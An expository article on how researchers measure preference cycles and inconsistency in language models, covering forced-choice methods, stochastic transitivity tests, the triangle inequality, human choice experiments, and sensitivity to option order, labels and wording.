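# Intransitive preferences in language models: how they are measured and whether to repair them

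## What it means for a language model to have intransitive preferences

Someone's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. The simplest violation is a preference cycle, in which they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Economists and psychologists have discussed such cycles in people since the 1950s. Large language models produce them too. They also sometimes lack consistency, giving different answers when only the order, labels or wording of a question changes.

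Intransitive preferences matter mainly because people rely on language models' answers. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, point out that people now use the models to stand in for survey respondents, help with peer review and answer ethical questions. A model whose choices run in a circle has no settled answer about which option is best. Researchers study how to measure these cycles, which is hard because a model's answers vary from one try to the next, and whether developers should remove them. According to an old argument in decision theory, cyclic preferences invite guaranteed losses, but some writers on AI safety think a degree of incoherence is safer than coherence that training has forced on a model.

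### Rankings and utility functions

A preference relation records how an agent compares each pair of options in some set. The usual notation is x ≻ y when the agent prefers x to y, and x ~ y when it is indifferent, that is, when the two are exactly equal in its eyes. Decision theorists normally ask two things of such a relation:

- Completeness: for any two options x and y, either x ≻ y, or y ≻ x, or x ~ y.
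- Transitivity: if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) calls preferences "coherent" if they are complete and transitive, and the word usually has this meaning in work on language models.

Preferences can be incomplete without being cyclic. An agent may have no preference between two options and yet not be indifferent between them, a condition known as a preferential gap. We can distinguish a gap from indifference by adding a small bonus to one option. Someone exactly indifferent between a career in law and a career in music would prefer law if it paid an extra ten dollars a year, while someone with a preferential gap would still have no preference.

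When preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, one can rank the options from best to worst, with ties where the agent is indifferent, and give higher-ranked options higher numbers and tied options the same number. This assignment is a utility function U, with U(x) > U(y) exactly when x ≻ y. Only the order of the numbers matters at this stage, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same preferences as scores of 100, 5 and 0.

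No utility function can represent a preference cycle. Suppose A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, and suppose some function U represents these preferences. Then U(A) > U(B), U(B) > U(C) and U(C) > U(A). Together, these imply U(A) > U(A), which is impossible whatever numbers U assigns.

If an agent strictly prefers one option in every pair, any cycle of more than three options contains a cycle of three. In the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A, if C ≻ A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A ≻ C, then A, C and D do. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three, so researchers can look for intransitivity by checking options three at a time. Three options make three pairs, which allow eight combinations of strict preferences. Six are rankings and two are cycles, one in each direction.

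### How researchers ask

The standard way to measure a model's preferences is the forced choice, a question that makes the model pick one of two options with no way to abstain. Mazeika and colleagues described two possible states of the world, labelled A and B, asked the model which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only the letter. Their 500 options ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth.

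Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that a forced choice imposes completeness on the data, since every answer looks like a strict preference even if the respondent was indifferent or had no view. A cycle in forced choices may therefore come from an agent that would have said "no preference" if the question had allowed it.

A language model does not always give the same answer when asked about the same pair, so one answer per pair is not enough. A model writes text in small units called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the odds of "A" against "B" are p to 1 − p at temperature 1, then at temperature T they are those odds raised to the power 1/T. So a model that answers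 "A" 70% of the time at temperature 1 will do so about 84% of the time at temperature 0.5 and about 60% of the time at temperature 2. At temperature 0 it always gives the more likely answer.

Temperature changes how lopsided the answers are, but in this arithmetic it never moves a probability across 50%. Results in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) are consistent with this. When they varied the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 in 20 models, how often a model's majority choices were free of cycles did not change systematically.

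Researchers therefore repeat the question and record the choice probability, the share of trials in which the model picks one option over the other. Mazeika and colleagues gave each prompt to a model ten times at temperature 1. Song and colleagues used models with publicly released weights, so instead of sampling they could read the probabilities of the two possible answers directly and rescale them to sum to one. This removes sampling error, but it is harder with commercial models, whose owners may not give steady access to those probabilities and may change the system without notice.

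The questioner also has to swap the two options and ask again, because some models tend to choose a particular letter or position whatever option is there. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. Asking in only one order would have shown a firm preference for whichever option came first. Averaging over the two orders gives each option 50%. Chawla and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and in four wordings, and replaced the letters with random identifiers.

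The number of questions grows quickly with the number of options. The 50 items in each of their sets make 1,225 pairs, and each pair needs eight versions of the question before any repetition. Five hundred options make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about in full, so Mazeika and colleagues used an algorithm to pick the comparisons likely to be most informative.

We still need a rule for turning a choice probability into a preference. The usual one is majority rule, which the choice theorists Block and Marschak set out around 1960. The psychologist Amos Tversky used it in the best-known experiment on cycles, reported in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He counted x as preferred to y if a person chose x more than half the time.

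### From raw answers to a cycle

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a questioner asks a model to choose between a bicycle, an armchair and a coffee machine, two at a time. The questioner presents each of the three pairs 20 times, ten times in each order. The model answers with a letter, so the questioner first has to convert each answer into a vote for a gift. When the pair is the bicycle and the armchair, "A" is a vote for the bicycle if the bicycle is option A, and a vote for the armchair if the order is reversed. The tally is as follows.

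| Pair | Votes for the first-named gift when it came first | Votes for it when it came second | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle against armchair | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 14/20 = 0.70 |
| Armchair against coffee machine | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 13/20 = 0.65 |
| Coffee machine against bicycle | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 12/20 = 0.60 |

Every probability in the last column is above one half, so by the majority rule the model prefers the bicycle to the armchair, the armchair to the coffee machine, and the coffee machine to the bicycle. No utility function can represent these preferences, because they form a cycle. If the last probability had been 0.40, the same rule would have ranked the bicycle first, the armchair second, and the coffee machine last.

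The cycle therefore depends on the third row, which is weak evidence for two reasons. First, a fair coin tossed 20 times comes up heads at least 12 times in about a quarter of all runs, so a model with no preference between the coffee machine and the bicycle could easily have produced that count. Second, in every row a gift does better when it comes first. If the questioner had always put the bicycle first, the coffee machine would have won only 4 of 10 votes against it, and the cycle would have disappeared.

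### People produce cycles too

A cycle can come from a sensible-looking way of comparing options that differ on more than one attribute, rather than from a mistake. Tversky gave the example of an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer picks the more experienced applicant when the scores are close and the higher scorer when the gap is large. Suppose three applicants score 120, 123 and 126, those with lower scores have more experience, and the employer ignores gaps of three points or less. The employer prefers the first applicant to the second and the second to the third because of their experience, but prefers the third to the first because their scores differ by six points.

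To see whether people choose this way, Tversky built five gambles. The first paid $5.00 with a chance of 7 in 24. Each later one paid 25 cents less and added one twenty-fourth to the chance, down to $4.00 with a chance of 11 in 24. The average winnings rose from $1.46 for the first gamble to $1.83 for the last. Cards showed the chance as the black part of a disc rather than as a number, which made small differences hard to judge. After a preliminary session with 18 Harvard undergraduates, Tversky kept the eight who tended to choose the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles and the better chance between the first and last. These eight came back once a week for five weeks, chose from each pair of gambles 20 times in total, and played one of their chosen gambles for real money at the end of each session.

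Six of the eight students had cycles in their majority choices, and for five of them the cycles were statistically significant on Tversky's test. The first student chose the better-paying gamble of each neighbouring pair in 75% to 85% of trials, but chose the first gamble over the last only 15% of the time. In an interview afterwards, one student described going by the prize when the gambles were close and by the chance of winning when they were far apart, which is much the same rule as the employer's. The students were nonetheless almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

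Researchers still dispute how many of Tversky's eight students had cyclic preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of an academic who meets a student at whichever of three places is nearest to that day's classroom. She teaches in three different buildings, so her ranking of the places changes from day to day. Each day's ranking is transitive, but over many weeks the places she chooses more often from each pair form a cycle. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested whether shifting rankings like these could account for Tversky's data, they could reject the idea for only one of the eight students. In their own replication, with 18 unscreened people, they also found one clear exception.

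*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) argues that this goes too far. Across four replications, it reports strong evidence against transitive majority choices for more than a fifth of participants, and against shifting rankings for about a quarter. These results indicate that a minority of people have real cycles, on gambles designed to bring them out. The share can be larger with other specially built lotteries. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) reports sets of lotteries for which a cycle was the most common pattern.

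Language models cycle on Tversky's gambles as well. Song and colleagues gave 20 models his three sets of gambles and two later ones, and sorted the cycles by direction. Out of 6,000 sets of three gambles, 222 produced cycles in the direction Tversky's rule predicts and 108 produced cycles in the opposite direction. The cycles clearly lean towards the human direction overall, but five of the models went mostly the other way.

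### What the word "preference" claims

A model "prefers" the bicycle, in the sense used here, if it picks the bicycle more often than not when someone asks in a certain way. This doesn't imply that the model feels anything about bicycles or wants one. Chawla and colleagues say explicitly that the model behaves as if orderings of the options generated its choices, and they make no claim about the mechanism. Song and colleagues likewise confine their findings to the structure of a model's outputs.

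Mazeika and colleagues take the orderliness they found in the choices of large models as evidence that these systems have values in a meaningful sense. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) give a reason for caution in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted a utility function to the choices of each of seven models, and the functions predicted about 94% of held-out choices. Then they gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and grant abstracts, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their piece won a competition. Other language models judged the pieces without knowing which outcome was at stake. In 51% of comparisons, pieces written for an outcome the model ranked high beat pieces written for one it ranked low, a rate indistinguishable from chance. When the models were simply urged to do well, their pieces beat those written for the same task without the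 urging in 77% of comparisons, so the models could write better and the judges could tell. A motive might show in other ways, but one would expect it to affect the quality of the writing.

The thin reading is enough for studying cycles. Suppose a model trades on someone's behalf and pays a little each time to swap a bicycle for a coffee machine, the coffee machine for an armchair, and the armchair for the bicycle. It ends up with the bicycle and less money, whether or not it wants anything. Decision theorists call this a money pump. A cycle found with a questionnaire leads to a money pump only if the model makes the same choices when it trades, which can't be taken for granted after Zhou and Ackerman's result.

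## How to tell a real preference cycle from random variation

A model whose ranking never changes can still give answers that form a cycle if the answers are partly random. The cycle among the bicycle, the armchair and the coffee machine may have arisen this way. Psychologists and economists have argued since the 1960s about how to distinguish cycles in someone's preferences from cycles produced by noisy answers, and researchers now apply their methods to language models.

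### Why counting cycles is not enough

The simplest measure of intransitivity is to ask about every pair once, take the options three at a time, and count how many of these triples form a cycle. Suppose a model ranks A above B and B above C, and for each pair gives the answer that fits this ranking with probability p, independently of its other answers. It can produce a cycle in two ways:

- It answers A over B, B over C, and C over A. Two answers fit the ranking and one does not, so the probability is p × p × (1 − p).
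- It answers B over A, C over B, and A over C. One answer fits the ranking and two do not, so the probability is p × (1 − p) × (1 − p).

The sum is p(1 − p) × [p + (1 − p)]. The bracket equals 1, so the chance of a cycle is p(1 − p), which is 25% at p = 0.5, 9% at p = 0.9, and about 1% at p = 0.99.

A low cycle rate may therefore show only that a model's choices vary little from sample to sample. Suppose a model picks the higher-ranked option in any pair 70% of the time at temperature 1, so that 21% of its triples are cycles. With the same ranking, the share would be 24% at temperature 2, 13% at temperature 0.5 and zero at temperature 0.

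Counting cycles is just as poor at detecting real ones when the answers are noisy. If a model's preferences run in a circle and it follows each link 60% of the time, its answers form a cycle in 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 28% of triples. A model with a consistent ranking that it follows 60% of the time produces cycles in 24%. Telling the two models apart would take many hundreds of triples.

Butler and Pogrebna say that a fixed ranking with random errors can produce cycles at most 25% of the time. This limit assumes that errors do not become more common as options get further apart in the ranking. If a model ranks A above B and B above C, and always follows that ranking on those two pairs but guesses between A and C, it forms a cycle half the time.

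The number of cyclic triples also depends heavily on where a departure from the ranking falls. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who prefers the higher-numbered of any two objects numbered 0 to 101, with one exception. Preferring object 0 to object 2 creates one cyclic triple, while preferring object 0 to object 101 creates 100. In their replication of Tversky's experiment, the one participant who clearly violated transitivity on Tversky's gambles produced 29 cycles in 200 triples. Another produced 39, although a model of shifting but transitive rankings fitted that person's choices perfectly.

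### A score that falls as the number of options grows

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, extend the count to larger groups of options. Their score, s_tran(K), is the share of groups of K options in which a model's answers contain no cycle of any length:

s_tran(K) = (number of sampled groups without a cycle) / (number of sampled groups)

They sample at most 1,000 groups. A score of 1 means that no sampled group contained a cycle.

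The score depends strongly on K, the number of options in a group. K options form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so there are 2^(K(K−1)/2) possible patterns of answers, and only K! of them are rankings. Liu and colleagues put the number of patterns at 2^K, which must be a mistake, because five options would then have 32 patterns but 120 rankings. The table shows the expected score for a model that answers at random, and for models that follow a fixed ranking 90% or 99% of the time, with independent errors.

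| Options in the group (K) | Random answers | Follows its ranking 90% of the time | Follows its ranking 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 91% | 99% |
| 4 | 38% | 75% | 97% |
| 5 | 12% | 55% | 94% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 2.5% | 70% |

So scores can be compared only at the same K. Liu and colleagues asked ten models which of two summaries of a text was more coherent. The models' s_tran(5) scores ranged from 82.5% for GPT-3.5 to 96.2% for Phi-3-medium, far above the 12% that random answers would give.

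Even so, a high score can come from the order in which the summaries are shown rather than from a ranking of the summaries themselves. Mistral-7B scored 95.1%, but it chose the same summary in only 59.9% of pairs when the two swapped places. The score uses only one order per pair, so a model that always chose the first summary would score 100%, because its answers would rank the summaries in the order the questions listed them.

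Liu and colleagues also found that models with higher transitivity scores gave more consistent answers when asked the same question ten times. They conclude that transitivity is a useful proxy for reliability, and they offer a training method, REPAIR, to increase it. But the formula p(1 − p) predicts the same correlation even if every model has a perfect ranking and the models differ only in how noisy their answers are.

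### Transitivity for choice probabilities

A better approach is to estimate P(A, B), the probability that a model chooses A over B, for each pair of options, and then test whether these probabilities are consistent with transitivity. There are two common ways to define transitivity for probabilities, and both assume that P(A, B) and P(B, C) are at least 1/2.

- Weak stochastic transitivity: P(A, C) is also at least 1/2.
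- Strong stochastic transitivity: P(A, C) is at least as large as the larger of P(A, B) and P(B, C).

If a model chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the weak condition requires it to choose A over C at least 50% of the time, and the strong condition at least 70%. The weak condition means that majority choices contain no cycle. It doesn't depend on how large the majorities are, so a probability of 0.501 counts as much as a probability of 1.

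The strong condition follows from a model of noisy choice in which every option has a score and a bigger gap in scores makes the choice more predictable. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) writes this as P(A, B) = F(s_A − s_B), where s_A and s_B are the scores and F is an increasing function. If A scores above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so P(A, C) is at least as large as P(A, B) and P(B, C).

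Two versions of this picture dominate the field. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 that each option's score varies from moment to moment around an average μ, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that people choose whichever option is higher at the time. If the scores vary independently,

P(A, B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, F is the logistic function:

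P(A, B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)) = e^s_A / (e^s_A + e^s_B).

The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are both random utility models, in which each option has a score plus random noise and the option with the higher total wins. With Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, a language model chooses A over B and B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies the strong condition, and so does Thurstone's if the noise has the same standard deviation for every option. If some options are noisier than others, Thurstone's model guarantees the weak condition but not the strong one.

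Neither model can represent a cycle, so fitting one to a set of answers produces a ranking even if the answers don't follow one. Researchers need a separate test of whether they do. Chawla and colleagues, for instance, check whether language models break the strong condition more often than random variation around a single ranking would produce.

The usual tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that finding no such evidence does not show that transitivity holds, since there may be too little data. His test instead assumes that transitivity fails, and measures how far the observed choices are from the nearest set of probabilities that would violate weak stochastic transitivity. It accepts transitivity at the 5% level only if this distance exceeds about 4.23.

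If the coffee machine had won only 8 of its 20 votes against the bicycle, the majority choices would have formed a ranking, but Toyoda's measure would be only about 0.8. With the same proportions, confirming the ranking would take more than 100 questions per pair.

### Three rankings that add up to a cycle

Someone who has a transitive ranking at every moment can still violate weak stochastic transitivity, so a violation doesn't prove that their preferences are cyclic. Suppose someone's ranking changes from one question to the next, and is ABC (from best to worst), BCA, or CAB, each a third of the time. A is above B in ABC and CAB, B is above C in ABC and BCA, and C is above A in BCA and CAB. This person therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 2/3, so their majority choices form a cycle.

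Choices can form a cycle in aggregate even when every ranking behind them is transitive. Condorcet found this pattern in voting in the eighteenth century. If one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The same can happen when one person's ranking changes between choices. Researchers often test for transitivity by checking that if A is chosen over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then A is also chosen over C at least half the time. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to treat failing this test, called weak stochastic transitivity, as proof of intransitive preferences, because the person may only have changed their mind between choices.

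They propose a different test, the triangle inequality:

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

Since P(A, C) = 1 − P(C, A), this is equivalent to P(A, B) + P(B, C) + P(C, A) ≤ 2. The limit holds because any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three links "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so a mixture of rankings can't agree with more than two on average. The same argument applied to the reverse cycle gives a lower limit of 1. For up to five options, choice probabilities can come from a mixture of rankings exactly when every triple meets these limits.

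The equal mixture of ABC, BCA and CAB has a total of 2, the maximum the inequality allows. The table compares it with other patterns of choice.

| Pattern of choices | P(A, B) | P(B, C) | P(C, A) | Total | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 1.58 | Holds | Holds |
| Equal mixture of ABC, BCA and CAB | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | Fails | Holds |
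| Bicycle, armchair, coffee machine | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 1.95 | Fails | Holds |
| Strong preference for A over B and B over C, weaker for A over C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 2.10 | Holds | Fails |
| Real cycle, each link followed 60% of the time | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.80 | Fails | Holds |
| Real cycle, each link followed 90% of the time | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.70 | Fails | Fails |

In the fourth row, the majority choices form a ranking, but no mixture of rankings can produce the percentages. Someone who ranks A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time must rank A above C at least 80% of the time. The person in this row chooses A over C only 70% of the time.

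Regenwetter and colleagues used the triangle inequality to re-examine the evidence for cycles in human preferences. The first student in Tversky's study broke six of the 20 inequalities for five gambles, but by so little that sampling error alone would produce a result at least that extreme about a third of the time. Of 107 published sets of choices pooled across participants, only four broke the inequality by a statistically significant margin, about as many as expected by chance. The test could detect violations, since in simulations with 20 choices per pair it rejected 77% of randomly generated sets of probabilities that no mixture of rankings could produce.

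Satisfying the triangle inequality is weak evidence against cycles, though, because many real cycles satisfy it too. As the fifth row shows, someone with truly cyclic preferences satisfies it if their answers are noisy enough. They violate it only if their answers follow the three links of the cycle more than two thirds of the time on average.

Transitive preferences can also violate the inequality. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023) give the example of someone who always ranks A above B above C, but makes a mistake 5% of the time on each neighbouring pair and 25% of the time on A against C. The total is 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15. Uneven errors could also explain the fourth row of the table. Butler and Pogrebna raise both problems, and partly for this reason they did not build their experiment around the inequality.

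### Human cycles that noise does not explain

Some human cycles occur too often for noise or changing rankings to be a likely explanation. If someone draws a new ranking of three options at random for each question, their choices will form a cycle at most one third of the time. An equal mixture of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB reaches this maximum, producing a cycle in one direction 8/27 of the time and in the other 1/27 of the time.

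Butler and Pogrebna gave 100 students choices between lotteries, including these three, each with three equally likely outcomes:

- £15, £15 or £3
- £10 for certain
- £27, £5 or £5

In the first round, 59% of the students' answers formed a cycle. In a second round, after other tasks, 60% did, and 26% of students produced the same cycle both times. This set of lotteries gave the most extreme result of the 11 sets. In most of the others, between 10% and 35% of answers were cyclic, which noise or changing rankings could explain.

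Alós-Ferrer and colleagues showed how to use response times to separate preferences from noise. Their method relies on two patterns that psychologists have documented since the 1890s. People take longer to choose and make more mistakes when two options seem nearly equal to them. A quick choice of x over y is therefore a sign that x seemed much better at that moment.

Their method counts x as preferred to y if, for every time limit, the person chose x within the limit at least as often as y. Choices of x then outnumber choices of y at every level of strength, so the average strength of preference must favour x. This holds whatever the shape of the noise, provided it averages to zero. If the method finds x preferred to y, y to z, and z to x, the preferences themselves are cyclic. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that even changes in the person's ranking cannot explain such a cycle, because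 any mixture of rankings is equivalent to a single ranking with noise that differs from pair to pair.

Researchers applied the method to two older lottery experiments, one in which 60 people made 960 choices each and another in which 30 people made 200 choices each. For every closed loop of options, such as A, B, C and back to A, they checked whether the method could identify the preference in every pair along the loop. For the average participant, it could for 21% of loops in the first experiment and 54% in the second. Of these fully identified loops, 19% in the first experiment and 14% in the second were real cycles.

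When majority choices formed a loop, the method confirmed a real preference cycle in 19% of cases in the first experiment and 40% in the second. The other loops could be either noise or real cycles.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) add a simpler check in a later version of the paper. If cycles came from noise, most should include at least one slow choice, because slow choices are noisier. But 54% of the cycles in majority choices in the first experiment, and 90% in the second, contained only choices that were faster than the participant's median.

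Many of the confirmed cycles came from small trades that people accepted one at a time but rejected in combination. In the first experiment, participants often gave up $1.27 of the prize to raise their chance of winning by 1 in 24, did the same again, and then preferred the original gamble to the one they ended up with. Tversky's students cycled in the opposite direction. Together with the evidence from Ranyard and colleagues that a minority of people have cyclic preferences, these results make it hard to argue that human cycles are only noise.

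### The same tests on language models

Response times don't show how close a choice is when a language model answers in a single token, because the model does about the same amount of computation for close and easy choices. But researchers can repeat a question as often as they like, because fatigue and memory of earlier answers don't affect the model's responses.

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, which Meta makes freely available to researchers. Five were base models, trained only to continue text. The other five were the Chat or Instruct versions of the same models, which Meta had trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions. The same group later gave Tversky's gambles to 20 models.

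The researchers used five sets of five gambles, three from Tversky and two from a later experiment. They presented every pair in both orders and in six formats that expressed the chance of winning and the prize differently. They repeated each question with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices. Because base models tended to ramble, the prompt ended with "I choose Gamble" and the model could add only one token.

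For each combination of model, gamble set and format, the researchers pooled the two orders, which gave 20 answers per pair. They then tested two kinds of transitivity:

- weak stochastic transitivity, which requires majority choices to form a ranking;
- the mixture model, which allows the ranking to change from one answer to the next, and which for five gambles amounts to the triangle inequality.

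They compared each with an unrestricted model that allows any choice probabilities. The comparison used a Bayes factor, which is the ratio of how well the two models predict the data. A ratio below 0.316 counted as substantial evidence against transitivity, and one above 3.16 as substantial evidence for it.

Of the 600 Bayes factors, only 11 showed a violation, ten of the mixture model and one of weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from Chat or Instruct versions, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six came from questions that gave the chance as a percentage and the prize with a dollar sign. Song and colleagues suggest that the further training these versions received may have made their answers more variable.

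The base models could have satisfied the mixture model without having preferences. A model that answered at random, or always picked the first gamble, would have a choice probability of about 1/2 for every pair once the two orders were pooled, and these probabilities easily satisfy the mixture model. Only a model with fairly definite answers can violate the triangle inequality, so the violations in the Chat and Instruct versions may be a sign that these models had something closer to preferences. We can't tell from the reported Bayes factors which explanation is right.

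The group's newest study found much less order in newer models. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of short scenes to GPT-5.2, Llama 4, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. In each scene someone violates a moral principle, such as loyalty or fairness, and the models had to choose which violation was worse. The scenes covered seven principles at six levels of severity, and the researchers presented every pair in both orders, which made 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They read the probability of each answer directly from the models instead of sampling answers.

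Majority choices formed a ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, whereas random answers about seven options would form one only about once in 400 tries. But the model followed its ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2. Only 13 sets fitted a mixture of rankings.

The results changed when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets. Four of the five models then satisfied both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model, and they ranked the principles in nearly the same order. Gemini's averages fitted the mixture model, although none of its 12 sets did. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averages did not match any ranking from the model's individual sets.

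Averaging can hide cycles because it pulls probabilities towards 1/2. If a model follows a cycle 90% of the time in one set and the reverse cycle 90% of the time in another, every average is 1/2 and both cycles disappear. Pooling the two orders of a question, a standard precaution against models that favour one position, carries the same risk. The risk was real here, because reversing the order changed the ranking or the violations of it in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity.

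## Answers that change with option order, labels and wording

Swapping two options, or labeling them 1 and 2 instead of A and B, doesn't change the options themselves. If a model's answer changes anyway, it depends partly on the format of the question. This inconsistency is distinct from a preference cycle, but it can produce cycles or hide them, because the result of any comparison in a chain may change with how the question is asked.

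Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) ran an early set of tests on five models in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*. They had the models compare or rank the four possible answers to each of 1,140 questions from the MMLU exam, instead of picking one. They set the temperature to 0, so random sampling should explain little of what they found.

| Model | Same choice after the options swap places | Transitivity score | Same favourite when ranking from worst to best | Same full ranking from worst to best |
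|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 76.6% | 94.6% | 73.4% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 73.4% | 96.3% | 70.1% | 30.3% |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 82.8% | 96.9% | 70.7% | 31.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.0% | 94.4% | 61.4% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.1% | 89.1% | 85.4% | 44.6% |
| Random answers | 49.9% | 59.4% | 25% | 4.2% |

### Swapping positions

The simplest test is to ask about each pair in both orders and count how often the same option wins. A model that always picked the first option would score 0%, and one that answered at random would score about 50%. GPT-4o scored 67%, the lowest of the five models, although it did best on the exam. One possible reason is that half the pairs in a four-answer question contain two wrong answers. A model that can identify the right answer may have no preference between two wrong ones, so its choice can depend on their order.

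The transitivity scores are much higher because Zhao and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, used only one order at a time, so a tendency to pick the first option does not lower the scores.

Position bias varies widely across models and tasks. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) covers 27 runs in which models chose between two texts, and they chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the run. Averages can also hide the bias. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), fixing the answers in one position changed the model's overall abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points, but the model switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of the questions when the positions changed.

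Offering a model the same option twice isolates its bias toward a label or position. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios described by expected return and risk. When options A and B were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models put more than 95% of the probability on one of the two labels. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, at about 58% to 42%.

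### Renaming the labels

When two options are swapped, the one that moves from first to second place usually also changes its letter from A to B. A questioner can separate the effects of position and letter by listing option B above option A. A model that tends to pick the first position will then answer "B", while one that tends to pick the letter A will still answer "A".

Models seem to favour both certain positions and certain letters, but the letter may matter more. In earlier work summarised in *Off-Target Effects*, Zheng and colleagues traced much of the bias to the label tokens. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a study in which 43 models favoured "A" even after the researchers randomised the order of the options. *GYROval* concludes that when researchers can see only a model's text output, the only workable remedy is to ask the question with the options in different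 positions.

Changing the whole set of labels has less effect. When Zhao and colleagues replaced letters with Arabic or Roman numerals, the new rankings were 87% to 93% similar to the old ones. Mazeika and colleagues tried label pairs such as Red and Blue, Alpha and Beta, and X and Y, and found that GPT-4o's fitted utilities stayed highly correlated. Because they had averaged over both orders, this result shows that the averaged ranking is stable, but individual answers could still depend heavily on the labels.

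### Rewording the question

To measure a framing effect, researchers need to know how often the answer would have changed without any rewording. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured this baseline in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B chose among five verdicts, including that the narrator was at fault, the other party was, or nobody was.

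| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs of the same question) | 8.3% |
| An irrelevant detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A remark that takes sides, such as that friends agree with the narrator | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| The model explains before giving its verdict, not after | 22.8% |
| The instructions move to the system prompt, which precedes the user's message | 22.5% |
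| No instructions, so that the model gives free-form advice | 55.0% |

Irrelevant details had no measurable effect, since they changed no more verdicts than repetition did. Retelling a story in the third person, however, changed 27.3% of verdicts, even though two reviewers who checked 100 of the rewritten posts judged that all of them kept the original conflict. One could defend some of these changes, because a reader may reasonably judge people differently when they tell their own story.

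A change of verdict is harder to defend when only the position of the instructions has changed. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models when asked the same thing repeatedly, but moving the instructions changed 39% of its verdicts. Models that reason at length before answering were not much better, and changed 19.4% of their verdicts between formats. The 55% figure for free-form advice is probably too high, because another model had to sort the advice into verdicts, and two people who sorted a sample agreed on only 66% of it.

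Most of the unstable verdicts were on close cases. Dilemmas on which a model's verdict varied when the same prompt was repeated also flipped more often when reworded. Verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped about half the time, while verdicts against the other party flipped only 9% of the time.

Models' answers to survey questions also change with the format. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the average answer by more than the standard deviation between people in different countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a second experiment, models rated cover letters written in different cultural styles, either side by side or one at a time. The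 format made a significant difference on three of six cultural dimensions.

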